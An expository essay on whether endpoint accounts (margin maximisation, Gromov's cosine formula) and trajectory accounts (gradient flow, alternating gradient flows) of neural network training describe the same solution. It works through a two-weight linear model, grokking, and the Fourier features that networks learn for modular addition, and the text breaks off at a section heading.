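# Whether endpoint and trajectory accounts of neural network learning describe the same solution

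## The two kinds of account and the task they share

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody chooses the final weights by hand, so we still have to explain why training arrived at these weights and not at others that would have matched the examples just as well.

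An endpoint account gives the final weights, or the function they produce, without following training. Typically, theorists choose a quantity that the finished network should minimize or maximize and work out the optimum on paper. A trajectory account describes how the weights move during training and derives the final network from that motion. For some small networks, theorists now have both kinds of account, and the formulas look much alike. The two may still describe different solutions, because training may never reach the optimum in the endpoint account, and the equations in the trajectory account may hold only early in training or only for certain starting weights.

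### Weights, loss and the path of training

A neural network is built from neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. A two-layer network has one layer of these neurons and a second set of weights that combines their outputs.

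The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For numerical targets, the usual loss is squared error, the squared difference between output and target. To pick one of several categories, the network gives each category a score, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, which falls as the right category's score rises relative to the others. A network interpolates when it fits all its training examples. It may still do badly on held-out examples, which researchers keep out of training to test whether the network generalises.

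The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps against the gradient:

new w = w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. As η shrinks, the path approaches a smooth curve called the gradient flow, which obeys the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w). Most trajectory accounts use the flow because differential equations are easier to solve than long chains of steps.

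Weight decay adds a pull on every weight towards zero. In the form that Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, use, the flow becomes

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − d w

with d for the strength of the decay. For plain gradient descent this amounts to adding a penalty of (d/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖², the squared norm, is the sum of the squared weights. Conventions differ by a factor of two: Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, writes the penalty without the half, so the same coefficient pulls twice as hard.

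The term "final weights" is sometimes imprecise. Under cross-entropy without weight decay, a network that classifies every training example correctly can usually still lower its loss by scaling up its weights, so the weights grow without limit. An endpoint account of such a network has to describe the direction in which the weights grow.

### One training example and two weights

The two kinds of account can diverge even in a model with two weights. Suppose a linear model predicts w1 x1 + w2 x2 and the true rule is x1 + 2 x2, so the right weights are (1, 2). The training data consist of one example, the input (1, 2) with target 5.

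Any pair of weights with w1 + 2 w2 = 5 fits this example perfectly. These pairs form a line that includes (1, 2), (3.4, 0.8) and (5, 0). On the held-out input (2, −1), whose true value is 0, these three fits predict 0, 6 and 10. The same thing happens in any linear model with more weights than training examples. As *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) explains, one fit then yields infinitely many others, because adding any vector that contributes nothing on the training inputs gives another fit. Here that vector is any multiple of (2, −1), which is at right angles to the training input.

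In a natural endpoint account, the solution is the fit with the smallest norm. That fit is (1, 2), the point on the line closest to the origin, and it happens to be the true rule.

With the loss L = ½ (w1 + 2 w2 − 5)², the gradient is the current error, w1 + 2 w2 − 5, times the vector (1, 2), so the weights can only move parallel to (1, 2). From (0, 0) they move to (1, 2) and stop, as the endpoint account predicts. From (3, 0) the prediction starts at 3 and has to rise by 2. Moving the weights by c times (1, 2) raises the prediction by 5c, so c must be 0.4, and the weights stop at (3.4, 0.8). These weights fit the training example exactly but still predict 6 for an input whose correct answer is 0.

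The first run is the simplest case of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to pick particular solutions among the many that fit. The loss does not favour small weights, but gradient flow from zero still finds the smallest weights that fit. The second run shows, more precisely, that gradient flow in this model ends at the fit nearest to its start. This is also the smallest fit only when the start lies on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). An endpoint formula can therefore cover every run that has no weight decay, but only if it takes the starting weights as an input.

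A small weight decay d changes the outcome of the second run. Write h = 2 w1 − w2 for the held-out prediction. The gradient of the loss points along (1, 2), and moving in that direction does not change h. Only the decay changes it, so dh/dt = −d h, and h falls from 6 as 6 exp(−d t). The training prediction s = w1 + 2 w2 obeys ds/dt = −5 (s − 5) − d s, so it approaches 25/(5 + d), just short of 5, at the much faster rate 5 + d. The run therefore fits its one example quickly, then moves slowly along the line of fits towards (1, 2).

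With a step size of 0.1 and d = 0.01, each step of gradient descent roughly halves the distance between the training prediction and its final value, but takes only a thousandth off the held-out prediction. The training fit is nearly perfect after ten steps, while the held-out error takes 693 steps to halve. Someone who stopped after 20 steps would find weights of about (3.35, 0.82) and reject the smallest-norm formula. After 5,000 steps they would find (1.01, 1.99) and accept it.

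Musat works through a similar example, a two-weight model trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. It reaches a low training loss near (0, 2) in about ten steps, and takes a few hundred to drift to (1, 1), the weights that add correctly. Boursier and colleagues prove a general version for smooth losses, assuming that the flow without decay stays bounded and reaches a well-behaved continuous set of minima. As the decay shrinks, the flow first behaves as if there were none. Then, at times of order 1/d, it drifts along the set of minima in the direction that reduces the norm. The endpoint therefore depends on the order of two limits. The run from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8) if the decay goes to zero before time goes to infinity, and at (1, 2) if the limits are taken in the opposite order.

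Their theorem concerns only optimisation and does not guarantee better predictions, as the two-weight model shows. If the true weights had been (3.4, 0.8), the same drift would have moved a held-out prediction from the correct value of 6 to 0. To prove that predictions improve late in training, one must also assume something about the data, as Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) do for linear regression in *To Grok Grokking*.

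### Modular addition

Both kinds of account have gone furthest on the task of modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where five hours after nine is two. There are p² possible input pairs, so the whole task fits in a table. Researchers usually train the network on part of the table and test it on the rest.

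Each number enters the network as a one-hot list of p entries, all 0 except for a single 1 that marks the number's place. For p = 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). This coding contains no information about how the numbers relate to each other, such as that 3 comes after 2. Any such structure in the trained network must have come from the sums.

The simplest network for the task has two layers and squares the total inside each neuron. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, introduced it in this role, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) writes it neuron by neuron. Each neuron has three lists of p weights, u and v for the two inputs and w for the output, and up to constant factors the network's score for answer c is

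score(c) = sum over neurons of (u[a] + v[b])² w[c]

The network outputs the answer with the highest score. Because the inputs are one-hot, the neuron adds the a-th entry of u to the b-th entry of v, then squares the sum. Squaring produces the product 2 u[a] v[b], the only term that depends on both a and b. Without it, each score would be the sum of one part that depends on a and another that depends on b, and no scores of that form can get the whole table right.

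A network like this has far more weights than there are sums to learn. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use p = 23 and 512 neurons, with a single input list per neuron that serves for both numbers. That makes 23,552 weights for a table of 529 sums. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where Do Features Come From?* that a network with squared activation can memorise its examples instead of finding a rule.

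What training tends to find instead is Fourier features. A Fourier feature is a list of weights shaped like a cosine wave over the numbers 0 to p − 1:

u[a] = A cos(2πka/p + φ)

The frequency k is the number of full waves that fit into the list, the phase φ shifts the wave sideways, and the amplitude A sets its height. For p = 5, k = 1, φ = 0 and A = 1, the list is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31. One can write any list of p numbers as a constant plus a sum of such waves, so their presence alone would mean little, but surprisingly few remain in each neuron after training. He and colleagues trained a network with a different activation function (ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero). Each of its 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies available for p = 23. Waves suit the task because the product of a cosine in a and a cosine in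 b contains a cosine in a + b, and Gromov used this fact to write down explicit weights for the whole network.

Both kinds of account arrive at these waves. In their endpoint account, Edelman and colleagues argue that training with a very small penalty tends towards the weights with the largest margin for their norm. The margin is the smallest gap, over all the examples, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong one. They then prove that in a wide enough network all such weights are cosine waves. Two other papers give trajectory accounts. In the one by He and colleagues, several frequencies grow at once inside each neuron, and the starting weights determine which one comes to dominate. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, the network acquires its Fourier features one after another. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for the trajectory approach in general in *There Will Be a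 Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They compare training to biological evolution and suspect that the mechanisms inside a network are best understood through the process that formed them.

### Same function, same features, same weights

In the two-weight model, two settings of the weights that give the same output for every input are identical, so comparing functions is equivalent to comparing weights. In a network, different weights can compute the same function, and "the same solution" can mean any of three things.

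Two networks have the same function if their outputs are equal on every input in the domain. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls this functional equivalence. Agreement on the training examples is not enough, as the fits (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8) show. For modular addition, one can check all p² inputs. But perfect accuracy on all of them does not establish that two networks have the same function, because both can rank the right answer first every time while their scores differ considerably.

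The strictest sense of "the same solution" is having the same weights, but even this must allow for some differences. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) opens with the example of swapping two neurons along with all their weights, which changes the list of weights but not the function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes a second freedom, which exists when scaling a neuron's summed input by some factor scales its output by a fixed power of that factor. If the neuron squares its summed input, for example, doubling its input weights quadruples its output, and dividing its output weights by four restores the original function. Two networks therefore count as having the same weights if they match after reordering and rescaling of this kind. An endpoint account that minimises the norm does single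 out one scaling, because rescaling changes the sum of squared weights even though it doesn't change the function.

The sense of "same features" lies between the two, and means that the networks compute equal internal quantities, such as waves of the same frequencies. This sense is the hardest to define. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem in the field, and they note that there is no single way to compare the internal representations of two networks. Results on modular addition already show how hard the word is to apply. Edelman and colleagues report that some networks add by composing rotations, like the hand of a clock, while others use a related procedure known as the "pizza" algorithm. Both procedures start by turning their inputs into waves, but their later steps differ.

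### Grokking as first reported

Much of the interest in modular arithmetic goes back to some training runs in which networks fit their training data long before they generalized. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the division table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached perfect only near the millionth. They named this delayed generalization grokking.

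For the network, division is closely related to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and dividing two powers means subtracting their exponents. Apart from zero, division modulo 97 is therefore subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, and a network that sees only arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the two.

Power and colleagues also found that the delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could still generalise. With larger sets, the two accuracy curves rose more nearly together. On a table of permutations, when 25 to 30 per cent of the entries were used for training, removing a further one per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. The network never generalised on some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y, where it only memorised the training entries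 even when given 95 per cent of the table. In networks that had learned modular addition, a plot of the output weights showed the numbers arranged in a ring, most clearly after training with weight decay.

They offered all this as an observation and established no mechanism. They suspected that noise in training might steer networks towards flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights change the loss less, and they planned to test whether flatness correlates with generalisation.

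The curves resemble the second run of the two-weight model, with its quick fit and slow drift. Of the changes to training that were tested, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others. But the famous division run used no weight decay. Gromov later saw the same delay in the two-layer network with squared activation, trained by plain gradient descent on squared error with no penalty on the weights. Under those conditions, the two-weight model would have stayed at (3.4, 0.8) permanently.

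## The case for deriving the end state directly

Gromov gives a short cosine formula for the weights of a network that performs modular addition, and networks trained on the task end up with weights of much the same form. If a formula already gives the finished network, studying the thousands of training steps may add little to an explanation of what the network computes.

Besides a formula, an endpoint account needs a reason why training should favour cosines, because very different weights also solve the task. The best reason so far is the theorem about margins that Edelman and colleagues describe.

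### Gromov's formula

In Gromov's formula, each neuron has one frequency k and two phases, φ for the first input and ψ for the second:

u[a] = cos(2πka/p + φ)

v[b] = cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

w[c] = cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ)

The output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. This relation is phase alignment, and the formula fails without it.

To see why it works, write x for the angle 2πka/p + φ and y for the angle 2πkb/p + ψ. Given the inputs a and b, the neuron adds cos x and cos y and squares the total:

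(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

It then multiplies the result by the output weight w[c]. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference between their angles plus half the cosine of the sum, so four of these five terms split in two. This gives nine terms in the neuron's contribution to the score for c. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) lists all nine. Each has the form cos(2πks/p + leftover phase), where s is some combination of a, b and c.

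| s | Size of term | Leftover phase | Leftover phase if ψ = φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | ½ | none | none |
| 2a − c | ¼ | φ − ψ | none |
| 2b − c | ¼ | ψ − φ | none |
| 2a + c | ¼ | 3φ + ψ | 4φ |
| 2b + c | ¼ | φ + 3ψ | 4φ |
| a + b + c | ½ | 2φ + 2ψ | 4φ |
| a − b − c | ½ | −2ψ | −2φ |
| a − b + c | ½ | 2φ | 2φ |
| c | 1 | φ + ψ | 2φ |

Now suppose that the network has many neurons with the same frequency and that their phases φ and ψ vary independently over the full circle. A cosine averages to zero when its phase does this. Eight of the nine terms cancel, and each neuron contributes on average

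½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is largest when c is the remainder of a + b. A single neuron gives a very noisy answer, but the noise differs from neuron to neuron and the signal doesn't.

Gromov draws the phases at random, so the cancellation is only approximate. With N neurons, the sum of the useful terms grows in proportion to N, while the sum of the terms with random phases grows roughly in proportion to √N, so the formula becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. The additional neurons repeat the same frequencies with different phases, which improves the cancellation.

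Nine neurons are enough to cancel the eight unwanted terms exactly if their phases φ and ψ cover every combination of 0°, 120° and 240°. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) also gives an exact finite-width solution, with at most 4p neurons when p is odd.

For example, if p = 7, a = 1 and b = 2, the right answer is 3. There are three distinct frequencies, 1, 2 and 3, because on whole numbers a wave of frequency 7 − k is the same as a wave of frequency k with the sign of its phase reversed. If the neurons are spread evenly over the phases and the scores are scaled appropriately, each frequency k contributes ½ cos(2πk(3 − c)/7) to the score for answer c.

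At c = 3 all three cosines equal 1, and the score is 1.5. At c = 2 they are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, which add up to −0.5, so the score is −0.25. Every other wrong answer also scores −0.25, because it gives the same three cosine values in some order. Frequency 1 alone would also rank the right answer first, but with a score of 0.5 against 0.31 for its neighbours 2 and 4, a lead of only 0.19. Using all three frequencies raises the lead to 1.75, because all three cosines equal 1 only at the right answer.

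These scores are 1.75 times an indicator function, which is 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere, minus 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from every score doesn't change which answer the network gives.

### One phase for both inputs

Because He and colleagues use the same input weights for both numbers, both input phases in their network equal φ, and phase alignment makes the output phase 2φ. As the last column of the table shows, the terms in 2a − c and 2b − c then have no leftover phase. No spread of phases can cancel these terms, so they produce extra peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b.

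For a = 1 and b = 2, the extra peaks are at 2 and 4. With the same scaling as before, the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate phases | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| One shared phase | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 | 1.25 | 0.375 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

He and colleagues call the second pattern a "flawed indicator". They prove that for any odd prime p the scores are proportional to

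−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b]

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 if it doesn't. Half of this expression gives the second row of scores. The proof assumes what they call full diversification: each frequency has the same number of neurons, all neurons have the same overall strength, and the doubled and quadrupled phases at each frequency cancel.

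The shared phase halves the lead of the right answer, from 1.75 to 0.875. The reason becomes clearer when one adds up the three remaining terms for a single frequency, which gives

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each frequency still peaks at the right answer, but its strength now depends on the difference between the inputs. For a = 1 and b = 2, frequencies 1, 2 and 3 have strengths of 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05. Because these strengths are so unequal, the three waves no longer cancel evenly at the wrong answers.

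Both networks get all 49 sums right using Fourier features at all three frequencies and phase alignment. In that sense they have the same features, but their scores differ, so they do not compute the same function. The difference shrinks in the probabilities that the networks assign to the answers. As the weights grow, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 despite the extra peaks, as He and colleagues show.

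They also measured how the spread of frequencies and phases affects the loss, using cosine weights set by hand in a network of 128 neurons. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all of them. When they kept all the frequencies but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82.

### Other weights that solve the same tasks

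Gromov's construction can also compute f(a) + g(b) modulo p for any two functions f and g, such as the sum of two squares. This requires replacing a with f(a) and b with g(b) in the input weights, and the rest of the argument stays the same. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives one using exponents, which turn multiplication into addition and division into subtraction.

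The same paper then combines such networks to compute arbitrary polynomials modulo p, including some that standard networks fail to learn. Good weights exist even for those, but training doesn't find them, so having a formula for good weights isn't enough to predict where training ends.

Modular addition itself has a similar gap, because cosines are not the only weights that work. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of the same type that memorises the table. It spends two neurons on each pair (a, b). The first has a weight of 1 for a, a weight of 1 for b and an output weight of ¼ on the right answer. The second is the same except that the weight for b and the output weight are negative. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, the two neurons together output 1 on the right answer when both a and b are present, and 0 in every other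 case. With 2p² neurons the network gets the whole table right, and its weights have no preferred frequency.

Even periodic weights don't have to be cosines. Gromov found experimentally that the cosine formula still works with other activations, including ReLU, if the network is wide enough. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) later proved this for ReLU. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that a wide ReLU network also reaches perfect accuracy with square waves in only the input layer or in both layers. An endpoint account therefore needs a criterion for ranking one of these solutions above the others.

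### The largest margin for a given norm

Morwani and colleagues answer this with the margin. Their paper contains the full proof of the result that Edelman and colleagues describe for a general audience. Scaling up all the weights of a network scales up its margin as well, so a comparison makes sense only between networks of the same size. They measure size with the L2,3 norm:

‖θ‖ = ( sum over neurons of (‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + ‖w‖²)^(3/2) )^(1/3)

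Here θ stands for all the weights. One cubes the ordinary length of each neuron's weight vector, adds the cubes and takes the cube root.

The cube in the L2,3 norm suits a network with squared activation. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, a factor of four from the square and two from the output weights, and also multiplies its cubed length by eight. One large neuron therefore produces the same output, with the same total cubed length, as eight copies half its size. The ordinary norm adds up squares, and the large neuron would contribute half as much to that sum as the eight copies, so the optimum would tend to have a few dominant neurons. The L2,3 norm lets theorists spread the computation over as many neurons as the cancellation needs. For ReLU networks, the ordinary norm already has this property.

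The next step is to prove that some particular network has the largest margin among all networks of norm 1. Morwani and colleagues do this with a certificate, a pair made up of a set of weights and a probability distribution over the training examples. The pair must satisfy two conditions:

- The distribution gives positive probability only to examples on which these weights have their smallest margin.
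- No other weights of norm 1 have a larger average margin under this distribution.

If both conditions hold, the weights are optimal, meaning that no other network's smallest margin is larger than theirs. Any other network's smallest margin is at most its average margin. By the second condition, that average is at most the average margin of these weights, which equals their smallest margin by the first condition.

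For modular addition, the uniform distribution over all p² sums works, so the remaining task is to find the weights with the largest average margin. The margin depends on the highest wrong score, and all the neurons together determine which wrong answer has that score. Morwani and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the highest wrong score with the average of the wrong scores. This never lowers the margin, and it makes no difference when all wrong answers score the same, as in the first row of the p = 7 example. The average margin then becomes a sum with one contribution from each neuron, so it is enough to find the best single neuron.

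Any neuron's three weight lists are sums of waves. At frequency k, call their amplitudes U, V and W and their phases α, β and γ. The terms u[a]² and v[b]² drop out, because each depends on only one of the inputs and so adds equally, on average, to right and wrong answers. The neuron's contribution to the average margin comes down to

p/(2(p − 1)) × sum over k of U V W cos(α + β − γ)

The phases do not affect the norm, so the best phases make every cosine equal to 1, which requires α + β = γ (phase alignment). For a given total of U² + V² + W², the product U V W is largest when the three amplitudes are equal.

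The formula also explains why a neuron should have only one frequency. If a neuron splits its weights evenly between two frequencies without changing its norm, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and each product of three amplitudes by a factor of about 2.83. Together, the two frequencies then contribute only 71 per cent of what one would. The best neuron therefore has a single frequency, equal amplitudes and aligned phases, as in Gromov's formula.

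To complete the certificate, Morwani and colleagues combine such neurons into a network that gives every wrong answer the same score. They expand cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) into four products of sines and cosines, and build each product from two neurons, using the same subtraction of squares as the memorising network. This takes eight neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, or 4(p − 1) in total. The right answer then scores (p − 1)/2 before scaling. Their appendix lists the wrong answers' score as 0. The sum of cosines is actually −½, but the proof requires only that these scores be equal.

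### What the theorem establishes

The theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons on the complete addition table for an odd prime p. The largest margin that such a network can have at norm 1 is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

and any network that reaches it satisfies two conditions. In every active neuron, the three weight lists are cosines with one common frequency, equal amplitudes and aligned phases. And every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

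The claim about all optimal networks follows from the certificate. Any other network with the same smallest margin must also have the largest possible average margin, so it can contain only neurons of the best kind and must have equal margins on all examples. Equal margins and equal wrong scores make the output an indicator function plus a constant, and an indicator contains all frequencies in equal strength. Each neuron supplies only one frequency, so the network must have neurons for every frequency.

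The theorem therefore fully determines the function. The output weights of each optimal neuron sum to zero, which fixes the constant. If M is the maximum margin, every optimal network of norm 1 gives the right answer a score of M(1 − 1/p) and each wrong answer a score of −M/p. These networks also all use the same set of frequencies.

Networks that reach the maximum margin can have different weights. For p = 7 the maximum margin is about 0.017. The construction of Morwani and colleagues reaches it with 24 neurons, and the network with nine phase combinations per frequency reaches it with 27. Turning every φ in the 27-neuron network by ten degrees, and the output phases with it, also changes the weights but keeps the function and the frequencies the same. With an endpoint account of this kind, we can predict which function and features the network will have, but not which of many possible sets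 of weights.

The two conditions on the neurons also do not guarantee the maximum margin. The network with the flawed indicator meets both, since every neuron has one frequency and aligned phases, and every frequency is present. But its lead on sums with two different inputs is half that of a network with separate phases and the same norm, so it has only half the maximum margin. Adjusting its phases cannot close the gap while each neuron uses one phase for both inputs. Cosine waves with aligned phases in a trained network are therefore evidence for the theorem's account of the features, but determining whether the network is optimal also requires measuring the margin.

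The width condition matters too. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single ReLU neuron on the task need not produce a single frequency. The theorem's proof does optimise neurons one by one, but that step is valid only because a wide network can combine them so that all the wrong answers score the same. A single neuron can't do this, so the counterexample does not contradict the theorem.

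### The assumptions about training

Nothing in the proof so far involves training. Morwani and colleagues make the connection with an earlier theorem by Wei and others, which concerns networks that minimise the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty:

average cross-entropy + λ‖θ‖^r

The objective is the training loss plus a penalty, λ‖w‖^r, where w is the network's weights, r is any fixed positive number and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The theorem applies to networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights, provided that some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. As λ goes to zero, the margin of the weights that globally minimise this objective, divided by their norm, approaches the maximum.

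The link to training thus depends on training finding a global minimum of the penalised loss, for a penalty close to zero. The order of limits is the one that led to the smallest weights in the two-weight model, where training finishes first and then the decay goes to zero. The theorem by Wei and others does not involve gradient descent, step sizes, starting weights or the number of steps, so it does not establish whether gradient descent reaches such a minimum.

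The addition theorem also requires a penalty that uses the L2,3 norm, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares. The training set must contain the whole addition table, because the proof relies on averages over all pairs of inputs. This leaves no held-out sums on which the network could generalise late.

Gromov's training runs used no penalty, so they fall outside these conditions, yet they still produced periodic weights with approximately aligned phases. This suggests that cosine features do not depend on the theorem's exact conditions, but it also means the theorem cannot fully explain why networks learn them.

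### Experiments on addition

Morwani and colleagues tested their predictions on addition modulo 71. They trained a network with squared activation on the full addition table for 40,000 steps of gradient descent, with an L2,3 penalty of strength 10⁻⁴. The network had 500 neurons, more than the 280 the theorem requires for this modulus. They started with a step size of 0.05 and doubled it ten times, up to 51.2, because the gradient shrinks exponentially late in training and progress would otherwise have been very slow.

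The margin, divided by the appropriate power of the norm, rose towards the predicted maximum. Edelman and colleagues show the same for p = 23. This is a demanding test because the theory predicts the maximum without being fitted to the trained network.

The weights agreed with the theorem as well. Morwani and colleagues measured the share of the squared wave amplitudes in each neuron's input weights that belonged to its strongest frequency. This share varied at random before training and was almost exactly 1 for all neurons afterwards. The neurons were spread almost evenly across all the frequencies. The theorem requires only that there be at least one neuron for each frequency, but an indicator needs all frequencies in equal strength, so one would expect neurons of similar size to be spread roughly evenly.

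They also trained a ReLU network with the ordinary squared penalty, for which they have no theorem. One frequency still dominated, typically accounting for about 90 per cent of the total, but the exact formula didn't hold, because the weights followed a less smooth curve than a cosine.

### Parity, groups and longer sums

Morwani and colleagues show that the same method predicts quite different features for other tasks. An explanation of modular addition alone would be of limited interest, since the cosines could be optimal because of some peculiarity of that task.

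In the sparse parity task, the input is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the network must find the product of k particular ones. The other entries are irrelevant. For a network that raises each neuron's total to the power k, with at least 2^(k−1) neurons and an L2,k+1 norm, they prove that the maximum margin is

k! √(2(k + 1)^(−(k+1)))

In every optimal network, each active neuron ignores the irrelevant entries and gives the k relevant ones weights of equal magnitude, with signs that match its output. A network of 40 neurons trained for 30,000 steps on the case n = 10 and k = 4 developed these weights, and its margin approached the predicted value.

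Their other extension is to finite groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, such as the permutations of five objects, combined by applying one after the other. Irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. These are basic ways of writing the elements as matrices so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In the optimal network, each neuron uses a single representation, and together the neurons use every representation except the trivial one.

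This group theorem has more conditions than the one for addition. It covers only groups whose irreducible representations are all real, so addition modulo an odd prime needs a separate proof. It also requires an inequality that holds for the permutations of up to five objects. Where the inequality fails, each neuron of an optimal network still uses one representation, but some representations may be missing. For the permutations of five objects, a network of 2,000 neurons approached the predicted margin, and each neuron came to use one representation.

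*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) recounts how other researchers solved group tasks with a different construction, based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. It also reports that later work brought the two descriptions together. Formulas that look unrelated can therefore describe closely related networks, which makes features harder to compare.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extend the addition theorem from two inputs to k. Their network raises each neuron's total to the power k, and they measure it with the L2,k+1 norm. The maximum margin is

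2(k!) / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) (p − 1) p^((k−1)/2))

which reduces to the earlier formula for k = 2. Each optimal neuron again has one frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its k input phases. Every frequency appears.

The proof requires a wide network of 2^(2k−2) (p − 1) neurons, so each additional input multiplies the width by four, although Li and colleagues note that fewer neurons might be enough. For k = 4 and p = 47, the formula gives 2,944 neurons. The researchers trained a network of this width on half of the possible sums and found neurons with almost pure single frequencies, spread nearly evenly over the whole range. The theorem assumes the complete table, so this result goes beyond what they proved. They also found two-dimensional cosine patterns in the attention weights of a one-layer transformer, which is even further from the network in the theorem.

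Part of this growth in width comes from the activation. Raising a sum to the power k produces many unwanted products, and the network needs neurons with different phases to cancel them. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* finds the same exponential growth when it applies the extended version of Gromov's formula to longer sums. A sine activation avoids the problem because the sum of the inputs can go directly into the angle. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a sine network that adds any fixed number of inputs with only 2p neurons.

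## The case for deriving the solution from the path of training

The margin theorem predicts that each neuron will end up with one frequency, but not which one, and it does not cover Gromov's networks, which were trained without a penalty. If the equations for gradient descent show how random weights become aligned waves, they explain the waves even if training never reaches the best possible network.

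Simon and colleagues make the general argument by proposing a "learning mechanics" that would treat training as physics treats motion, with gradients in place of forces. Training is unusually well suited to this because researchers know the exact rule that moves the weights and can record every weight at every step. The approach is hard because the weights move in such complex ways.

They present their comparison with evolution as a hope, and they want learning mechanics to complement the study of finished networks rather than replace it. Their list of open problems may contain a stronger argument. An endpoint account has to specify which quantity training minimises or maximises. Many researchers believe that deep networks favour simple functions, but theorists have identified the exact measure of simplicity only in very specific settings. A trajectory account doesn't require that measure,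 only the loss, the data, the update rule and the starting weights.

### Dormant and active neurons

*Alternating Gradient Flows* gives a trajectory account of two-layer networks that start from very small weights and train on squared error. At any moment in training, it classes neurons as dormant if their weights are so close to zero that they barely affect the output, and as active if their weights have grown large enough to affect it noticeably.

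The residual r is the part of the target that the active neurons do not yet produce. Dormant neurons hardly change the residual, so each of them moves as if the other dormant neurons did not exist. What drives a dormant neuron is its utility:

utility(θ) = average over all inputs of f(x; θ) · r(x)

Here θ is the neuron's weights and f(x; θ) is its output on input x. The dot means multiplying the neuron's output by the residual, answer by answer, and adding up the results. A neuron has high utility if its output resembles the remaining error, so making the neuron larger would reduce the loss.

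Under gradient flow, a dormant neuron's direction turns towards higher utility while its length grows. With squared activation, a neuron's output grows as the cube of its length, and the flow becomes approximately

d(direction)/dt = length × (uphill slope of the utility)

d(length)/dt = 3 × length² × (utility of the current direction)

The slope in the first equation is measured along the sphere of directions. If the length is 0.01, the direction turns at a rate proportional to 0.01, but the length grows at a rate proportional to 0.0001. The neuron can therefore turn a long way while it is still tiny.

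The second equation also gives the time at which a neuron becomes active. Dividing by length² shows that 1/length falls at a rate of three times the utility. *Alternating Gradient Flows* counts a neuron as active once its length reaches 1, which happens when three times the utility, added up over time, equals 1/(starting length) − 1. For a neuron that starts with length 0.01, this threshold is 99. Each dormant neuron has its own threshold, and the first neuron to reach its threshold becomes active.

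The active neurons then adjust together until they reach a minimum of the loss. This leaves a new residual, and the dormant neurons continue changing from their current lengths and directions until one becomes active. The loss is nearly flat while this happens and drops sharply when the neuron joins the active group. On each plateau the network is near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions, so researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

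The alternating scheme approximates gradient flow. *Alternating Gradient Flows* proves that the two converge as the starting weights shrink to zero, but the proof covers only diagonal linear networks, a simple linear model. For modular addition, the evidence is simulations that closely follow the training curves.

### Fourier features in order of strength

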